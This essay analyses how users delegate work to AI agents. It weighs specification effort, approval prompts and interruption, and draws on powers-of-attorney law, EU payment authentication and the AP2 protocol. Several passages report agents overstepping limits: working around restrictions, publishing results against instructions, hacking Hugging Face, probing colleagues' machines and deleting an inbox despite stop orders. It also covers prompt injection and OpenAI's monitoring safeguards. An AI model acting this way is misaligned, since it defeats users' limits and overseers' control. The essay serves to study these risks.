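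Scoped delegation gains her 60 − 40 = 20 minutes, and an open-ended mandate gains her 60 − 30 = 30 minutes on average, so she does better without specifying if she counts only minutes. If better software cuts the time she spends specifying to 15 minutes, scoped delegation gains her 45 minutes, which is more than the open-ended mandate does.

But she doesn't know the expected loss and has to guess. If she guesses 10 minutes, the open-ended mandate seems to gain her 50 minutes, so even a 15-minute specification doesn't seem worth writing.

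| Cost of specifying | Gain from scoped delegation | Real gain from an open-ended mandate | Gain she expects from an open-ended mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 45 | 30 | 50 |

Let *s* be the time a user needs to write a specification, *l* the time she should expect to lose by giving an open-ended mandate instead, and *p* the loss she perceives. She would do better to specify whenever *s* is less than *l*, but she will do so only when *s* is less than *p*. If *l* is 30 minutes and *p* is 10, she won't write a specification that takes between 10 and 30 minutes, even though it would save her time on average. Making specification easier helps her if it brings *s* below 10 minutes. Telling her how often similar jobs have gone wrong also helps, because it raises *p*. But that information won't change her choice if specifying takes 40 minutes, because the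 open-ended mandate is then the better choice even if she knows the risk exactly.

She may also count only 10 of the 30 lost minutes without misjudging anything, if she considers only her own time and the other 20 fall on customers who have to ring up about appointments the agent got wrong. Herley's bank customers were in a similar position, because the bank paid when a thief emptied their accounts. The boiler firm's assistant is even further removed from the loss, because he spends the minutes on the form but the owner bears the loss if customers leave.

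### How easier specification can increase the total loss

The same arithmetic can count against the argument. Suppose a firm's staff have 100 tasks that each take 60 minutes to do by hand and 70 minutes to specify. Nobody specifies them, because doing the work is faster. The staff delegate some of the tasks with open-ended mandates, at an expected loss of 30 minutes each, and do the others by hand, either because those seem riskier to delegate or because they want to make the decisions themselves.

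Then new software cuts the time needed to specify a task to 15 minutes, and the staff delegate all 100 tasks with a stated scope. Agents with good specifications still make some mistakes, at an assumed expected loss of 3 minutes per task, or 300 minutes in total. Before the change, each open-ended mandate carried an expected loss of 30 minutes, so the total has fallen only if the staff had delegated more than 10 tasks that way. It falls from 1,200 minutes to 300 if they had delegated 40, and doubles from 150 to 300 if they had delegated 5.

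The threshold depends on how much people lose through their own mistakes when they work by hand. If they lose a minute per task, the change reduces the total loss when they had already been handing over seven or more tasks. In all these cases the staff gain a great deal of time. Delegating everything saves them 4,500 minutes after subtracting the time spent specifying, far more than the 300 they expect to lose. A rise in the total loss is a problem mainly when it falls on other people or when the lost minutes represent harm that nobody can repair.

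The example also assumes that everyone who used open-ended mandates switches to the easier specification. People who perceive a loss of 10 minutes would not spend 15 minutes to avoid it. Suppose the staff keep their 40 open-ended mandates, and only the 60 tasks they used to do by hand move to scoped delegation. The expected loss then rises from 1,200 minutes to 1,380. Easier specification reduces the loss only if the people who use open-ended mandates adopt it, and they see the least reason to change.

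Yan's experiment comes closest to testing whether heavy specification drives people to open-ended mandates. Participants who set standing rules had an easy way to state a scope but mostly put the decision off, and 16 of the 35 chose "ask" for all four kinds of consequence. Only 10 of their 140 rules were "allow", so they did not rush to hand over control, but only 16 were "never". The rules cut the number of prompts per person from 18 to about 11. Including the time spent setting the rules, though, participants spent 129 seconds on permissions, against 142 seconds for those who approved every action, and the difference could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, because people set the rules once but keep getting prompts. The experiment also simulated only one day with 18 actions, so participants had little burden to escape.

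*Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests that a useful specification may already take little effort to write. Agents chose the wrong target or went too far mainly when the instruction didn't identify the target. Loose wording about what to do with the target mattered less, as long as only one target fit the instruction. So the owner could prevent many mistakes with a few words, such as "only the customer table in the old database". If that is typical, many people may write vague instructions because they don't know which few words matter, rather than to avoid 40 minutes of work, and a faster way of writing specifications won't help them find those words.

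The burden can also become lighter because the user no longer decides anything. In *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) questioned an approach to security that moves decisions from users to systems, or to remote organisations whose policies the systems enforce. An agent product that sets the limits itself would relieve the owner in the same way. Her delegation would be formally scoped, but the software company would have chosen the scope.

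### People who want to keep some of the work

When specifying a task takes a lot of work, people may do the task themselves instead of handing it over without limits. They would lose time but keep every decision. The die-roll experiments suggest that some people would do this, since about half of the participants chose to report for themselves whichever interface they had.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a broader survey of 289 US adults with some experience of AI, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine of the survey's 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and emotional support. For each task, they said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if the system could do the whole thing.

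| How much of the task | Share of 2,601 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

In a third of the answers, people thus wanted little or no automation, even though the question was about a system that could do everything. Preferences varied by area. In communication, people gave the AI the entire task in 25 per cent of answers. In mental health and emotional support, they did so in only 10 per cent, and in 32 per cent they gave it none of the task.

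Trust was the strongest predictor. On a five-point scale, each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with about half a point more automation, after controlling for other differences between tasks and people. Each extra point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling was associated with slightly less automation, about 0.08 points. These associations don't show that trust or worry caused the preference, but they fit the two ways the example in minutes could change. Someone who trusts the agent more will perceive a smaller loss from an open-ended mandate. Someone who values doing or deciding things herself gets a benefit that the example leaves out. If making her own decisions is worth more than 10 minutes to the owner, she will choose to specify even if it takes 40 minutes.

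People who wanted any AI involvement also described how they would like the AI to do the task. In nearly half of the usable answers, they asked it to act or to produce the finished result. In two-thirds they asked for help or collaboration, and in a quarter they asked for both. The paper interprets these answers as a pattern of bounded autonomy, where the AI carries out much of the task and the person keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to coordinate appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for the person, but the true share may be higher, since the question did not ask about oversight and people may have taken it for granted.

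Participants gave opinions about imagined tasks. None of them had to write a specification or answer a series of prompts, and the paper acknowledges that preferences may change once people experience that effort. Participants were also unusually comfortable with the technology, with 62 per cent reporting a positive attitude to AI. The survey is good evidence that many people don't want to hand over everything, but it didn't test what they would do when keeping control takes 40 minutes.

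### Taking the open-ended option away

An employer or a software company could refuse to run an agent without a specification. The owner in the example would then choose between specifying the task and doing it by hand. If specifying took 40 minutes, she would specify, since she would still save 20. The rule would take up 10 more minutes of her time on average but give her more control. If specifying took 70 minutes, she would do the work herself. A ban on open-ended mandates therefore leads to scoped delegation only when specifying takes less time than doing the task by hand. Laws that require people to spell out certain powers have the same effect for those powers.

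The history of computer security suggests that people would look for ways around such a ban. The slides on the compliance budget mention a railway company's glossy brochure in which passwords were visible on a whiteboard. Employees who find the rules unrealistic may also create alternative behaviours, according to *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on Bentham's Gaze by security researchers at University College London. Herley notes that when websites demand strong passwords, people choose the weakest they can get away with. The boiler firm's assistant could fill in a compulsory "scope" box with "whatever is needed to finish the job", which would meet the requirement but give the agent an open-ended mandate.

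A limit on the agent's access is harder to get around. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however clever it is. But the owner still has to decide what to withhold. If she withholds the firm's card details, a job that turns out to need them will stop until she provides them. If that happens every week, she may well let the agent keep them.

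### From prompts and passwords to written instructions

Most of the evidence for this argument concerns passwords, security policies and approval prompts, which differ from written specifications in important ways. Employees follow a security policy for their employer's benefit and may never see the attack it prevents. A person who specifies her own task can see the benefit the same day, because the agent does better work. People may undervalue this benefit, since the workers in the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues rated the AI as less helpful even though specifying had improved their briefs. Even so, the benefit is larger and comes sooner than that of a strong password.

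Prompts also interrupt people who are trying to do something else. People may be more willing to think before the work begins, and one sentence in a specification can settle many later questions, so they might tolerate ten minutes of specifying much better than ten minutes of prompts. But a prompt takes only a click to answer, and people who don't know what to specify may find that easier than filling an empty box.

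The experienced users in the study by Petridis and colleagues did not skimp on their instructions to an AI, but the researchers had set aside time for writing them and did not offer the choice of writing one line and moving on. No experiment has yet offered people that choice and varied how long the specification takes, so nobody knows how long it would have to take before they started handing over open-ended mandates, or whether they would switch to doing the work by hand before that point.

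People's willingness to write specifications should also depend on whether agents obey them. Herley points out that a strong password is useless on a computer with a keylogger, so the user has no reason to make the effort. Written limits are similarly useless if agents ignore them. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to. Someone who has heard that story may refuse to give an agent access to her email, or she may grant access without writing the instruction because she expects the agent to ignore it.

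## Limits and interruptions while the agent is working

Both sides of the dispute assume that agents mostly keep to written limits. If they don't, users gain little safety by replacing open-ended mandates with scoped delegation.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October 2026 has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own products within them, and users direct the model within what the developers allow.

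OpenAI is strictest about models that act on a user's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, gives the example of a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model must propose a scope with a budget of at most $4,000 and a twenty-four-hour deadline. It must then stay within both limits, even if exceeding them would benefit the user.

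Here the model drafts the specification, so the user spends very little effort, but she decides something only if she reads it. The limits also need interpreting. If a hotel's refundable deposit raises the total to $4,200 for three days, the agent has to guess whether the user's limit applies to all money paid out or only to money spent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers too clear to teach much about difficult cases.

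OpenAI also covers loose instructions. In another example from Clubic, a user tells the model to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The user's instruction resembles "maximize profit" on the dial in the die-roll experiments, and OpenAI doesn't want its models to treat it as permission to lie.

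According to thezvi, the new version also tells the model not to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the owner of the boiler firm forbids her agent to write to customers, the agent may not have a second agent write to them. Another new section requires the model to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down.

OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. The blogger regrets the change but also passes on an AI-generated assessment that it makes no practical difference. If an agent's owner tells it not to worry about side effects, that one sentence may remove a protection she would have wanted.

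The model is supposed to let users lift their own limits. If a user has asked it to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and then orders a chocolate cake, it should ask him once and order the cake if he confirms. thezvi would let people set rules for themselves that take considerable effort to undo. This matters for tired users, because a rule against deleting records that they can override with one click is no stronger than an approval prompt.

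OpenAI does not want models to exceed their instructions to serve a good cause. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which models should not pursue on their own initiative. They should follow the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result.

Anthropic's counterpart is a written "constitution", which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes as a set of principles that guides its models' behaviour. In thezvi's comparison, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document mostly contains rules of action. A principal can check a rule such as "never exceed the budget" against the agent's records, but that rule doesn't help with the deposit. A model with good judgment might handle the deposit well, but she would find it harder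 to confirm that judgment in advance.

### Whether models keep to the limits

CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI has published tests of their compliance, but it says the questions cover only text exchanges and that it measures agents' behaviour internally. The published scores therefore don't show how often an agent respects a budget.

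OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model acted against instructions and got around technical restrictions. In one case, the user had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it published them on a public site, as the instructions for the benchmark it was working on asked participants to do. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access.

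OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. An agent may therefore obey a limit for months only because the limit never blocks its work. The boiler firm owner's rule against spending money has no effect on a job that free tools can finish. It matters when only a paid conversion tool would work, which is also when a persistent agent is most likely to break it.

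A limit can therefore give very little protection even if the agent usually obeys it. In the earlier example, an open-ended mandate carried a one-in-twenty chance of a mistake that takes ten hours to repair, which is an expected loss of 30 minutes. Suppose the owner writes a limit that would prevent every such mistake, but her agent ignores it in one job out of twenty. If the agent does so at random, the limit still saves her 28.5 of the 30 minutes on average. If the agent does so in exactly the jobs where the mistake would happen, the limit saves her nothing, although the agent obeyed it 95 per cent of the time.

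The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model closer to what people wanted. If other developers' models have the same weakness, a specification controls the agent less reliably in long unattended jobs, where the principal relies on it most.

Outsiders can also undermine the limits an owner sets. Willison worries less about accidental damage by agents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. An agent that moves three thousand customer records will read whatever anyone has typed into the notes field, and a stranger's instructions there could override the owner's limits.

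These incidents don't show that limits usually fail, because OpenAI chose which ones to describe and gave no rates, and the model was experimental and in limited use. CNA also connects the revised Model Spec with scrutiny after another incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. These cases show that a written limit on a capable agent can fail even if it is not badly worded, so the owner would be unwise to rely on a written limit alone to protect her customer list.

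One of OpenAI's new safeguards is a monitoring system that reviews the whole course of a job for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The system reviews the whole job because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

The company tested its safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But it gave no figures, and its low-severity cases included a model that tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, which those employees might have considered more serious.

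### Control by stopping the agent

If limits are unreliable and approval prompts tire people out, a principal might do better to watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic defends a version of this view in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), arguing that good oversight does not require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Chin and colleagues' definition of control gives the view some support, because it includes being able to change or stop the work.

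Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but only single actions in other companies' products built on its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something needs correcting.

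The study predates the automatic check that Anthropic introduced in March 2026, so users who approved every action automatically had no second model reviewing those actions. Much of their remaining control came from interrupting the agent and from any checking they did afterwards.

Interruptions can have little to do with oversight, though. Anthropic had its model Claude sort half a million interruptions and half a million completed turns by cause. The table lists the most common reasons for each.

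| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Because it was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Because they had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
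| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Corrections and changed requirements account for 37 per cent of interruptions. If the share is the same among experienced users, they redirect the agent in about 3 per cent of turns. That may be enough if the other turns went well, but we can't tell from the data how many of them also needed correcting.

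### Other explanations for the pattern

The users with 750 sessions are only those beginners who kept using the agent. Suppose 100 people start using it equally often, and 20 always approve everything automatically while 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the agent, automatic approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic's figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Many of these unusually committed users may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

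Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so beginners who never opened the settings were counted as careful supervisors. Anthropic recognises that part of the rise may only reflect the time people take to find an option they already wanted. The automatic check became the default on several plans in August 2026, so a count of beginners' sessions since then would show far less manual approval even if beginners were as cautious as before.

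Longer turns could explain the rise in interruptions. If a user has a 5 per cent chance of interrupting during any given minute, the chance over two minutes is nearly 10 per cent. Experienced users whose turns ran a little under twice as long as beginners' would therefore interrupt 9 per cent of them, even if they watched no more closely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

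Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the rise among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, since the staff figures track one group over time and the customer figures compare users by experience. But if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the number of interruptions is a poor measure of control unless one also knows how many were needed.

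Anthropic acknowledges several limits of its data. The data comes only from its own models, Claude classified it, and Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software, which people can test before they release it. In law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so a user would often not know when to interrupt.

The company also draws a policy conclusion that suits its business, warning that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands supports this warning, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But the warning doesn't apply to limits set in advance. A rule requiring the owner to state a spending limit before the agent started would take her a minute to follow and wouldn't interrupt her.

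### When the agent asks

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

Nearly 60 per cent of the stops were to offer a choice, clarify a request or get approval, all of which return a decision to the user. In effect, she writes part of the specification during the work, by answering concrete questions she didn't have to foresee. This reduces her effort and leaves the decision with her. The owner who said nothing about duplicates can settle the matter in a few words when the agent asks which of two phone numbers to keep.

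An agent has to notice that there is something to ask before it can ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as the one that presents a plan may affect how often it stops. Anthropic also measured the complexity of tasks rather than their danger, and a simple task can be dangerous. Willison's example of accidental damage, clearing a live company database, can take one short command. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that agents tended to act on incomplete instructions regardless of the possible damage, so an owner can't count on being asked about welcome messages.

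### When stopping comes in time

An interruption can replace a stated limit when the agent works slowly, its progress is visible and its mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an agent is reformatting the addresses in a copy of the customer database at 20 a minute, and the owner checks the result every ten minutes. If it starts dropping flat numbers just after a check, it will have spoiled 200 addresses by the next one. She then stops it, restores those 200 from the original and tells it to keep flat numbers. She didn't have to anticipate the problem, and a written rule would have saved her very little work.

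Interrupting can even be better than specifying if people recognise what they want only when they see it. The owner may be unable to describe the right tone for a notice to her customers, but she will know the tone is wrong after reading two lines of a draft that begins "Dear Valued Partner".

Interruption often comes too late when actions are fast and irreversible. If the agent carries out *r* actions a minute and the owner takes *d* minutes to notice a problem and stop it, *r* × *d* actions have already happened. Suppose the new system sends its welcome messages at a rate of 600 a minute. If she is watching the screen and reacts within 30 seconds, 300 customers have already received one. If she looks every ten minutes, all three thousand may go out between looks. Only a limit written before the import, or better still a switch that turns the messages off, works in time. When a single action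 does all the damage, such as deleting the firm's only copy of its records, her reaction time makes no difference.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions from products built on its models and classed 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. To interrupt them in time, a person would need to know which ones they were, whereas a rule that the agent must ask before contacting a customer identifies many of them in advance.

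Stopping can also do harm. If the owner halts the import halfway through, some customers are in the new system and some only in the old one, and an engineer who checks the wrong one may miss a safety warning about a boiler. To stop safely, she needs sensible stopping points, such as the end of each batch of fifty records, and someone has to plan them before the work starts. The agent must also obey the order to stop. In the case Yan describes, the agent deleting a researcher's inbox did not.

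Watching becomes much harder with many agents. If the owner runs twelve agents and watches each for a minute in turn, each works unobserved for eleven minutes out of every twelve, which is long enough to send all the welcome messages twice. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, and Claude tended to overestimate that involvement.

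Even watching each agent constantly might not be enough. One agent may be removing duplicate records while another sends out reminders for annual boiler services from the same list. If the first wrongly merges two households, the second will leave one of them out, and someone watching only one of the agents will see nothing wrong. The owner could have software watch all twelve and pause any that breaks a limit, as OpenAI's monitoring system does for a single long job. But she would have to specify the limits, for instance that no agent may remove a customer from the list while reminders are going out.

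## Laws that require some powers to be granted expressly

An agent that obeys every written limit can still do harm that the principal forgot to rule out. To guard against some kinds of harm, the law denies agents certain powers unless the principal's instructions name them, however broad the instructions are in other respects.

### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that authorises someone to manage another person's property and sign in her name. Many people sign one so that a relative can pay their bills if they become too ill to do it themselves. The relative, known as the attorney, doesn't have to be a lawyer.

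The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is the model for the law on this subject in most American states. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft statutes, wrote the Act, and each state decides whether to enact it. Michigan joined 30 other states and the District of Columbia when its version took effect on 1 July 2024, according to Miller Canfield's *Michigan's Uniform Power of Attorney Act Goes into Effect Today* (2024). Utah's 2026 code also contains the provision on express grants, which Counsel Stack's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2026) reproduces.

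Under that provision, section 201, an attorney may do the following only if the document expressly says so:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which decide who takes over jointly owned property when one owner dies;
- create or change a beneficiary, such as the person who will receive a life insurance payment;
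- pass his authority on to someone else;
- give up the principal's right to a survivor's benefit from an annuity or retirement plan;
- use powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for example as a trustee;
- refuse property that would otherwise come to the principal (states may leave this one out).

A general grant is enough for ordinary business, including large transactions. An attorney authorised to do everything the principal could do may sell or mortgage her house, close her bank accounts and liquidate her company. But he needs express authority to give away her property, even an old piano.

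The list therefore isn't based on the sums involved. The drafters say in their comments that they chose these acts because of the risk to the principal's property and to her plans for who inherits it. If the attorney sells her house at a fair price, she gets the money, but if the attorney gives it away, she gets nothing. Changing the beneficiary of her life insurance takes no money from her while she is alive, so she may never notice the change, and she can't object once she has died. The drafters accept that she may have good reasons to grant such powers, and hope that she will get advice first.

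When a law requires a power to be granted expressly, a person who carelessly signs a general grant no longer gives that power away. A 1988 model statute allowed an attorney with general authority over insurance to name the beneficiary of a policy. Under the 2006 Act, the same authority lets the attorney buy insurance and pay the premiums, but not name the beneficiary.

### Initials on a form

NCCUSL also offers an optional form for lawyers and the public. It lists 13 ordinary subjects, from real estate to taxes, and the principal initials each one she wants the attorney to handle, or a single line marked "All Preceding Subjects" to include them all. The next part lists powers under a warning that they could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it at her death. She has to initial each of these separately, because this part has no line for granting them all.

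A principal who wants her son to look after her ordinary affairs therefore writes her initials once. If she also wants him to have all eight dangerous powers, she writes her initials nine times. The drafters say the separate initials should make her aware of how serious these grants are and reduce the risk that she makes one by accident.

Writing nine sets of initials takes less than a minute, so if the form works, it does so by making the signer name each power rather than by being laborious. This fits the follow-up to the die-roll experiments, in which people behaved more honestly when the researchers relabelled the dial, although it took no more effort to use.

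Even a power the principal has initialled has limits unless she changes them. The Act caps the size of gifts to each recipient, and an attorney who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may not use her property to benefit himself or his dependants. Authority to make gifts would not by itself let a carer make one to himself.

Under Florida Senate's *709.2201 Authority of agent* (2023), a clause giving the attorney authority to do "all acts that the principal can do" grants no authority, whereas under the uniform Act it would cover all 13 ordinary subjects. FindLaw still listed the Florida rule as current in January 2025.

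Florida's rule comes closer to banning open-ended mandates. If the argument against heavy specification is right, lawyers and form publishers would respond by writing one long list of every ordinary power and reusing it for each client, who would sign a more explicit document without understanding it any better. The uniform Act avoids some of this by letting people be brief about ordinary matters, so that the few lines requiring separate initials stand out.

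### Whether the rule prevents abuse

In explaining the Act, the drafters rely on expert opinion rather than counts of abuse. They cite a national survey of lawyers, with 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions, in which more than 70 per cent agreed that a statute should require express wording for gifts and include safeguards against abuse. The lawyers evidently saw a danger, but the survey can't show how often attorneys steal from their principals or whether express wording reduces such theft. Nobody seems to have compared abuse before and after a state adopted the rule.

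Even with such figures, the effect might be hard to find. An attorney with ordinary banking powers can withdraw the principal's savings and illegally spend them on himself without having any of the eight listed powers. The list probably does more to restrain an attorney who tries to stay within his authority, such as a son who thinks his mother would want him to share out her savings early.

The list also works partly because other people can check it. If the son asks an insurer to change the beneficiary on his mother's policy, the insurer can ask for the document and look for her initials. The Act generally obliges banks and others to accept a properly acknowledged power of attorney (some states apply this only to the standard form), but they may refuse if they believe in good faith that the attorney lacks the authority or if they have reported suspected abuse. The limit therefore doesn't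 depend entirely on the attorney obeying it, unlike a written instruction that an AI agent is free to ignore.

### Payments tied to an amount and a payee

A power of attorney may last for decades after one signature, but people must approve payments many times a month under payment rules. In the EU, banks and other payment companies must confirm a customer's identity in at least two independent ways, such as a password and a phone, for many electronic payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for these checks, known as strong customer authentication.

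For a remote payment, such as an online purchase, the customer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and her approval covers only that amount and that payee. Suppose the boiler firm owes a parts supplier €1,840. The owner approves the payment on her phone, which produces a code. If a criminal changes the account number or raises the amount to €18,400, the code no longer works.

The regulation lets payment companies skip authentication in several situations:

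- For small remote payments, they may do so within caps on the size of each payment and on what has gone through since the customer last authenticated.
- For a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as a monthly rent, she authenticates when she sets up the series.
- For payees on a list of trusted names, she authenticates when she adds the name, and her bank may then let payments to that payee through whatever the amount.

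These exemptions relax the rule in different ways. With small payments, the customer makes no decision about each one, and the caps limit the damage. With a series, she makes one full decision that covers many payments. With a trusted list, she decides which payees are safe but sets no limit on the amount. If the owner lists the supplier to save time on €200 orders, a mistaken €20,000 payment may go through under the same exemption.

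A payment approval is more like an approval prompt than a specification, because someone else has already filled in the details. But it shows the amount and the payee's name, which almost anyone can judge, whereas a coding agent's prompt often shows only a command. Customers may still approve payments without looking, much as users of coding agents get approval fatigue. Even then, a criminal can't use an approval for €1,840 to take a different sum.

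The EU is replacing the legislation behind these standards. Negotiators agreed a package in November 2025 that includes a new Payment Services Regulation, and Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026. Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), expected formal adoption and publication in the second half of 2026, with firms having to comply from the first half of 2028. Most of the detailed technical standards are due 12 to 18 months after the regulation enters into force, according to PwC's *EU's new payments framework* (2026). The 2018 standards therefore still applied in autumn 2026.

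The new regulation keeps strong authentication and makes it clearer when firms must apply it. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes clearer rules for payments that a merchant starts, such as subscription charges. Firms must also offer authentication free of charge, adapt it for vulnerable customers and not make it depend on a smartphone alone. These requirements make authentication easier for customers, who still decide whether to approve a payment.

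### Signed mandates for shopping agents

An agent that shops while its user is asleep can't easily meet a rule that ties each approval to one amount and one payee, because neither may be known when she goes to bed. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for shops and payment companies to verify what a user has allowed her agent to buy. AP2 is a technical standard, and no law requires firms to adopt it. Working groups at FIDO, an industry body for secure sign-in, are due to develop it further.

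AP2 records the user's permission in a mandate, a digital document whose cryptographic signature reveals any later change. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. When the user is present, she sees the finished order and signs both mandates. Each is tied to that order, much as EU law links an approval to a payment.

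If she will be absent, she signs "open" mandates beforehand, which set limits without fixing the exact purchase. An open mandate is therefore nearly the opposite of an open-ended one. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, by the payment company Worldline, gives the example of a mandate to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, for less than €250. When the trainers go on sale, the agent signs the final order with its own key and sends it with the shopper's mandate.

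The shop and the payment companies then check the order against her limits. They must do this in ordinary program code, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers, so that an agent can't get past a price limit by being persuasive. The designers treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker. A language model must not run the user's consent screen either.

Code must be able to evaluate any limit in AP2, so anyone who adds a new kind of limit must define its format and an exact method for testing it. A maximum price is easy to define this way. But a participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues feared that an AI would choose a database too sophisticated for his team, and he could have expressed that worry as a limit only through a crude substitute, such as a list of approved products.

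The agent may not present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection of the earlier attempt, because otherwise it could use one permission for several purchases. This safeguard depends on the agent following the rule. A shop that sees the mandate for the first time may be unable to tell that the agent has already used it elsewhere, although a payment company that handles both purchases might notice. The designers also recommend that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, to limit the time for misuse.

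The user may contribute less than her signature suggests. The agent works out what she wants, using a method the designers leave open, and drafts the mandate for her to sign. If she asks for trainers and the agent drafts a limit of €400, she has to notice the figure. AP2 lets firms use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, so a shop could show that she signed for up to €400, but not that she had thought about the amount. A stronger signature wouldn't help the tenant who signed his lease without reading it either.

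Regulators do not seem to have decided, as of late 2026, whether signing an open mandate counts as strong authentication for a payment that the agent makes later. The difficulty is that "less than €250" is not a specific amount. The EU's treatment of payments that merchants start is clearer and might help, because the customer is absent then too, but a purchase that her own agent starts is a different case. Until regulators decide, a firm can't be sure that an AP2 mandate meets its legal obligations. A user who finds mandates tiresome can also give her agent her card number instead.

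### Who does the work, and who reads

The three schemes demand effort at different points, and they divide it differently between the person and others.

| | Uniform Power of Attorney Act | EU payment rules | AP2 with the user absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs express permission | Eight listed powers | Remote payments, unless an exemption applies | Any purchase, through limits signed beforehand |
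| Who drafts the terms | The legislature lists the powers; the principal may add instructions | The shop or the customer enters the amount and payee | The agent drafts the limits |
| What the person does | Initials each listed power on the optional form | Approves the payment | Signs the limits |
| If she does nothing | The attorney lacks the power | The payment doesn't go through | The shop must not complete the order |
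| Who can check | Banks, insurers and courts | The payment company | The shop and payment companies, in code |

There seems to be no good measurement of how many people read a power of attorney, a payment screen or an AP2 mandate before approving it. But the consequences of not reading differ. Someone who skips the dangerous powers on the optional form withholds them, because a power left blank is not granted, whereas someone who clicks "allow" on a coding agent's prompt without reading it grants whatever the prompt contains. The form therefore protects people who don't read it, as long as they leave those powers blank.

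A requirement to grant powers expressly protects people much less when someone else guides them through the form. A son who wants control of his mother's savings might bring her the form himself and show her where to initial. Her initials would look the same as those of a principal who had thought about each power. An AI agent that drafts its own permissions is in the son's position, even if it means no harm, and so is a software company whose setup screen has every box already ticked.

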